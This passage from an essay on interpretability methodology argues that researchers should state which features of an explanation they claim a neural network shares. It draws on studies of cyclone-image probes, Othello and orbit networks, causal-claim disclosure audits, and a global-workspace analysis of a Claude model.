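With games and simulated planets, researchers have the advantage of knowing the true state exactly. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on real satellite images of tropical cyclones, which examined whether general-purpose vision networks not trained on storm physics accurately represent a storm's strength. The dataset, TC-Bench, contains 2,601 storms after cleaning, drawn from around the world between 1980 and 2024.

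They define a standard called structural isomorphism. Despite its name, it allows some error, unlike isomorphism in logic:

z = Ay + ε_μ(y)

Here y is the physical state, such as the pressure at the storm's centre, and z is the network's activations. A is a linear map that loses no information about y, ε is the error, and μ is the regime, such as moderate or intense storms. The same A must work in every regime, and the error in each must stay small and not change sharply as y changes.

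The stations show why the definition includes every regime. If y is a station's distance from A in kilometres and z is its reading, then z = y is exactly right for the three western stations. For D it predicts 8, but the reading is 3. The average error over the four stations is only 1.25, which hides the complete failure of the match at one end of the line.

If a network meets the standard, three things follow, and Yao and colleagues tested each with linear probes:

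- A probe can recover the storm's pressure from a single image.
- When the pressure changes, the probe's estimate changes by about the same amount.
- The recovered pressure and wind speed obey known physical relations.

A storm counted as intense if its central pressure was below 980 hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. All the networks did noticeably worse on intense storms. Their estimates of change over three hours also got worse, especially below 920 hPa. The test of physical relations used the fact that a storm near the equator has stronger winds than one farther away with the same central pressure. The networks got the size of this difference wrong by about 20 per cent for moderate storms and 55 per cent for intense ones, which would be an error of about 8 knots if the real difference were 15 knots.

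The likely cause is that strong storms look alike. A storm at 905 hPa has almost the same eye and clouds as one at 915 hPa, and the networks produce similar activations for the two images. In DINOv3, the best of the single-image networks, the activations for intense storms varied along about 60 per cent fewer dimensions.

Yao and colleagues considered whether the images contain too little information. They trained another network from scratch to predict pressure, and its average error on intense storms was 0.4, measured in units of the spread of pressures in its test set. A nonlinear probe on DINOv3 had an error of 0.47, so the general-purpose network seems to have lost some information that the images contain. The evidence for such a loss is weaker for video networks, two of which had errors of about 0.33 and 0.35, although the units may not be exactly comparable. The network trained from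 scratch was tested only on intense storms, so its results don't show how much harder these storms are than moderate ones.

None of these tests shows that the networks use pressure for anything, so even a perfect score wouldn't meet Williams's or Harding's standards. A failed test is more informative, because a network can't use a difference that its activations have lost. Yao and colleagues likewise treat their standard as necessary but not sufficient for a representation that scientists can rely on.

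### Poor, local or absent

The studies differ in what they tested, so their results don't add up to one level of accuracy.

| Study | What matched | What failed | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, 2022–2024 | the contents of the squares and their effect on moves | a compact procedure for updating the board | boards of other sizes |
| Street map, 2024 | the next legal turn | consistency over longer routes | use of the map for new tasks |
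| Line and Othello, 2025 | legal moves | reliance on the full state in new tasks | what the activations contain |
| Orbits, 2025 | future positions | forces and Newton's quantities in new tasks | what the activations contain |
| Cyclones, 2026 | pressure in moderate storms, approximately | fine differences, changes and wind relations in intense storms | whether the networks use pressure |

Researchers disagree about whether such patchy results count as evidence of a world model. Millière and Buckner start from a modest definition, on which a world model is a representation that preserves structure and guides behaviour. The first Othello network meets this definition. They add that a stricter definition could also require the representation to be consistent across the whole domain, or to support planning. There is evidence that the network's representation is not consistent across the whole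 domain, and no evidence that the network plays out future moves before choosing one.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* takes the stricter view that a world model should be abstract and easy to use, like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system whose parts move as the planets do. It compares the Othello network's many narrow rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well with a complicated system of circles. The comparison is apt, but Ptolemy's system is still a model of the heavens, even though astronomers regard it as a poor one. The comparison therefore suggests that the network has a poor world model rather than none.

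A poor representation may be wrong anywhere, a local one should be reliable within certain limits, and if there is none, success on the original task is no reason to expect success on another. The orbit network seems to have no representation of forces, since no sample of solar systems produced the right law. The vision networks fit the local description better. Their limit of 980 hPa is reasonable because an eye becomes common in satellite images at roughly that pressure, and meteorologists had a reason to draw a line there before anyone tested the networks. The Othello network trained on championship games may also have a local representation, but its limits are harder to state. It plays well until someone makes a legal move that a champion wouldn't, and nobody has a simple description of those moves.

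## Should a claim state which features are meant to be shared?

A limit such as 980 hPa helps readers only if the claim includes it. The researcher's claim that the station network "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station" includes no such limit. The researcher can therefore respond to the failed westbound swaps by saying the claim covered only eastbound trips, and to the false spacing by saying it didn't cover distances. Both replies may be honest, but nobody can check them, because the claim's wording fits both the broad and the narrow reading. The critic can't tell whether a bad result shows an error in the claim or only a simplification, and the researcher can narrow the claim after any failed test.

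Research groups can also misunderstand each other for this reason. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their experiments differed.

One remedy is for researchers to write down, before they test an explanation, which of its features they expect the network to share, which they expect it not to share, and which they are undecided about. This would be a construal in Weisberg's sense, which specifies what the parts stand for, what the explanation covers and how close the fit must be. The undecided features would make up what Hesse calls the neutral analogy.

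### A construal for something nobody designed

Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, applies the idea of a construal to whole networks. He argues that large language models can serve as scientific models of a public language (the conventions a community of speakers shares) rather than of one speaker's mental processes. The network is then the model and the language is the target, so the fidelity in question is fidelity to the world.

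Grindrod considers the objection that a construal can't guide the construction of a network, because training determines what the network's parts do. He answers that researchers can work out the construal afterwards. Suppose a network accurately classifies sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, which suggests that it tracks syntactic relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Christopher Manning and others showed in 2020 that a linear transformation of a network's activations can recover such relations. If further probing located the components responsible, researchers would have an assignment for this part of the language. They could refine it by comparing networks. If several networks succeed in the same way despite a difference in design, that difference doesn't belong in the construal.

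This shows that a trained network can have a construal, but researchers can't test their results against a list they drew up from those same results. They would have to try the list on sentences or networks they hadn't used to make it. They would also have to defend their choice of target, because some critics say that a language network is only a model of its training text. Grindrod replies that engineers train networks further on other data, test them on new text and take steps to prevent memorisation. These practices are a good reason to think that a network is more than a copy of its training text, but a weaker reason to think that its target is the public language rather than the kind of writing found online.

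### What papers disclose now

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule for papers that make causal claims about networks. Their concern is identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to single out the cause that a paper names. They ask researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about associations.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
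3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Their worked example is a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and others, who used patching to find the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Under the rule, the paper would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway involved, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour. A year later, other researchers showed that a related form of patching can produce its effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

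To find out how common such omissions are, Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a separate section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it run a test that could refute them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

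The two papers in the last cell were critiques of methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so they don't offer these numbers as estimates for the whole field.

They then had two people code 30 papers independently. Neither found a separate section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. These were frequent. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

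κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, and κ was 0.26, which implies that Pₑ was about 42 per cent. Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement as further evidence that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but a vague coding rule would also lower agreement.

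A more serious limit, which Lin and Liu also report, is that the coders of the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. They still describe the absence of separate sections as the robust finding. An abstract can't show what sections the main text contains, so the best evidence for this finding is the smaller audit, in which the coder searched the main texts.

Their rule would also leave part of the station problem unsolved. A researcher could list every assumption behind the swaps without saying whether the claim covers westbound trips. The rule only requires researchers to explain why their evidence supports the claim, so they would still need a construal to state what the claim is.

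### When the wording is stronger than the evidence

A claim's verb can also make it unclear. In their own *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a network's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Evidence | Supports | Doesn't support |
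|---|---|---|---|
| Association | activations predict refusal | refusal can be decoded from this layer | this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | changing the activations changes how often the network refuses | intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | this is *the* refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | for one harmful answer, a particular change would have produced a refusal | the change would have worked in this case | it would work on other prompts |

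Some claims on the top rung are easier to establish for networks than for people, because a researcher can rerun a trip from A with only the reading changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on this rung. These remain difficult to establish because they require ruling out other pathways.

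To compare claims with evidence, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. The gap is how many rungs higher the wording is than the method. For example, a probe result is on the first rung, so a paper that reports it as "the network encodes plurals" has a gap of 2 if "encodes" counts as third-rung language. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap, 76 of one rung and 23 of two. The figure was 47 per cent without the claims that had a gap only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit". Gaps were more common in papers on circuits than in papers on practical applications, with average rates of 64 and 35 per cent.

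These figures are less certain than the range of 47 to 54 per cent suggests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original judgements under human supervision. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, repeated them from fixed instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The models' agreement on which rung each claim's wording belonged on was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the results as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, because the study measured how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings were right.

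The paper uses "encodes" inconsistently. The instructions for annotators put the verb on the third rung, but the checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probe result described with this verb therefore has a gap of 2 under the instructions and no gap under the checklist. If specialists can't give "encodes" one meaning within a paper about wording, other researchers can't rely on it to tell readers what they are claiming. The rest of the checklist is more useful, since researchers who follow it report the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out and the cases to which the claim applies.

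### From a paragraph to a public record

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends similar steps. Researchers should state the questions, admissible explanations and error measure they chose, report how uncertain the result is, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. They should also compare the network with random ones, as in the BERT experiment. This can take little compute, because 20 random networks are enough to allow a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Researchers needn't use formal notation, as long as they could state their choices if asked.

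Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that would stay in use after a paper is published. Researchers could post failed replications, partial results and criticisms there, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn everyone following the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false. An auditor could ask whether the researchers had stated a hypothesis before or after they saw the results, which readers need to know to recognise a retreat. Nobody has yet tested the platform with users, so the proposal isn't evidence that such a system works.

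### A network likened to a brain

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) shows what a list of intended matches can look like. It compares part of the language network Claude Sonnet 4.5 with global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a shopping plan, which people can describe and control, unlike the processing that adjusts their posture. In Hesse's terms, the brain's workspace is the model and the network is the target.

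Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that the network could put into words. They calculated how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the last layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = 𝔼[∂h_last / ∂h]

The matrix J converts activations from a middle layer into scores for the words they make the network more likely to say. Averaging over contexts removes effects that occur only in one context. Usually only a few of the words' directions are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that such small combinations can produce the "J-space".

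In one experiment, the network read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The network then answered "French" when asked for the language and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. The swap changed what the network could report and reason about, but not its routine text prediction.

The introduction to the paper makes it possible to sort the features of the brain's workspace into three groups.

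| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| its contents can be put into words | claimed as shared |
| a person can call up a content and hold it in mind | claimed as shared |
| deliberate reasoning relies on it | claimed as shared |
| many different tasks can use the same content | claimed as shared |
| most processing happens outside it | claimed as shared |
| its capacity is limited | claimed as shared |
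| many circuits write to it and read from it | claimed as shared |
| its inputs come from separate, specialised processors | disclaimed |
| recurrent loops broadcast its contents | disclaimed |
| entry is sudden and competitive ("ignition") | left open |
| subjective experience accompanies access to it | left open |

A critic can use this list to see which objections count. The paper already concedes that the network has no recurrent loops, so pointing that out only repeats the concession, although someone who thinks loops are essential to a workspace can still reject the comparison. If swaps in the J-space had left the network's reports and reasoning unchanged, that would have refuted a claimed match. The title is less careful than the introduction, because "Form a global workspace" suggests a complete match, while the introduction claims many of the functions and only some of the architecture.

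The claimed matches also have different kinds of support. Gurnee and colleagues selected the representations because the network could put them into words, so the first match was guaranteed, while the others could have failed. A list of intended matches should therefore mark any that researchers used to find the explanation.

The introduction lists limited capacity as a similarity between the network and the brain but doesn't specify how close the two capacities are. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the paper's estimate of about 25 active concepts is far above the usual three or four for human working memory. Later analyses suggested that many of these concepts belong together and that the J-space holds only about six coherent ideas. Whether capacity counts as shared depends on which estimate is compared with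 the human figure and how close the two have to be.

Dehaene and Naccache are well placed to judge the comparison, but they also have an interest in it. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited their comments, and their version of the theory inspired much of the work. They suggested testing for ignition by showing the network an image at gradually increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. Analyses added after their first draft found a similar pattern when the evidence was ambiguous. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settled on one interpretation. Holding a concept in mind also made the network moderately worse at arithmetic, which suggests competition for space. Dehaene and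 Naccache still think it is unclear whether the network's limits resemble the brain's.

### The claim about the stations, rewritten

The researcher's claim can take the same form. It needs two columns because the explanation may share a feature with the network that the network does not share with the railway. The researcher could have filled them in as follows before the westbound swaps.

| Feature | Explanation and network | Network and railway |
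|---|---|---|
| the order of the stations | claimed | claimed |
| even spacing | claimed | disclaimed |
| the order produces the eastbound answers | claimed | does not apply |
| the order produces the westbound answers | left open | does not apply |
| no other part of the network stores the order | left open | does not apply |

In words, the claim would be:

*One direction in the network's activations stores the four stations in order, with readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. On eastbound trips, the network outputs the station with the next higher reading, and this should correctly predict its answer after all six eastbound swaps. The readings match the order of the real stations but not the distances between them. Nobody has tested whether westbound answers depend on the readings, or whether the network also stores the order elsewhere.*

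A reader can tell from this version that one eastbound swap with the wrong answer would refute it. The distances are no longer an objection, because the researcher has said that they don't match. The six westbound swaps now settle a question the claim left open instead of refuting it, but the researcher also couldn't have counted them as confirmed predictions if they had succeeded.

After those swaps, the researcher can add that westbound answers don't depend on these readings. The swaps alone don't show that the answers come from a lookup table, since they would leave many other procedures unaffected too. The lookup-table claim needs its own row and its own experiment, such as changing one entry in the lookup table and checking that only the corresponding answer changes.

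### Objections to the requirement

Exploratory work can't meet this requirement in advance. Gurnee and colleagues went looking for representations that the network could report and were surprised to find that the same ones had the other functions. Requiring them to list those functions at the start would have been pointless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration. But the list only has to come before the test, so a researcher can explore freely, write the list and then test it on new inputs. A paper without a list may still be good science if it presents the result as a hypothesis.

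A follower of Hesse might add that the undecided features are often the most valuable part of a comparison, so researchers shouldn't commit themselves too early. The category "left open" exists for this reason. Ignition was in that category, so Dehaene and Naccache knew what to test next. But no list of open features can be complete. Dehaene and Naccache also raised a difference that the introduction doesn't discuss. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. A feature missing from a list may be one that nobody thought of, so readers shouldn't assume that the researcher has ruled it out.

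The worry that disclosure will become boilerplate is harder to answer. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from empty ones, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. But Lin and Liu's own coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed anything, so reviewers may find the distinction difficult too. Asking researchers to state the result that would refute each claimed match should help, because "an eastbound swap that gives the wrong station" is harder to copy from one paper to the next than "our method has limitations". None of the proposals comes with evidence that disclosure makes interpretability claims more accurate. Lin and Liu point to economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions, and acknowledge that economists still argue about identification.

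Researchers could also choose the list to make their explanation look better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* only requires them to report such a choice. If a researcher limits the claim to eastbound trips and reports it, the explanation gets a perfect score, but readers can see that it covers only half the network's answers. An engineer who runs trains in both directions still has to decide whether half is enough, because a precise and honest claim can be too narrow to be useful.

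Even a realist who thinks that the network, not the author's intentions, determines what an explanation has to match needs a list of the features meant to be shared. The network determines whether its westbound answers depend on the stored order, but not whether the sentence "it uses the order to predict the next station" is about westbound trips. Someone has to settle what the sentence means before the network can make it true or false. The realist is still right that a disclaimer can't make an explanation complete. If the goal is to describe the whole procedure that the network learned, an explanation that leaves out the westbound trips is incomplete, even if every match on its list is real.
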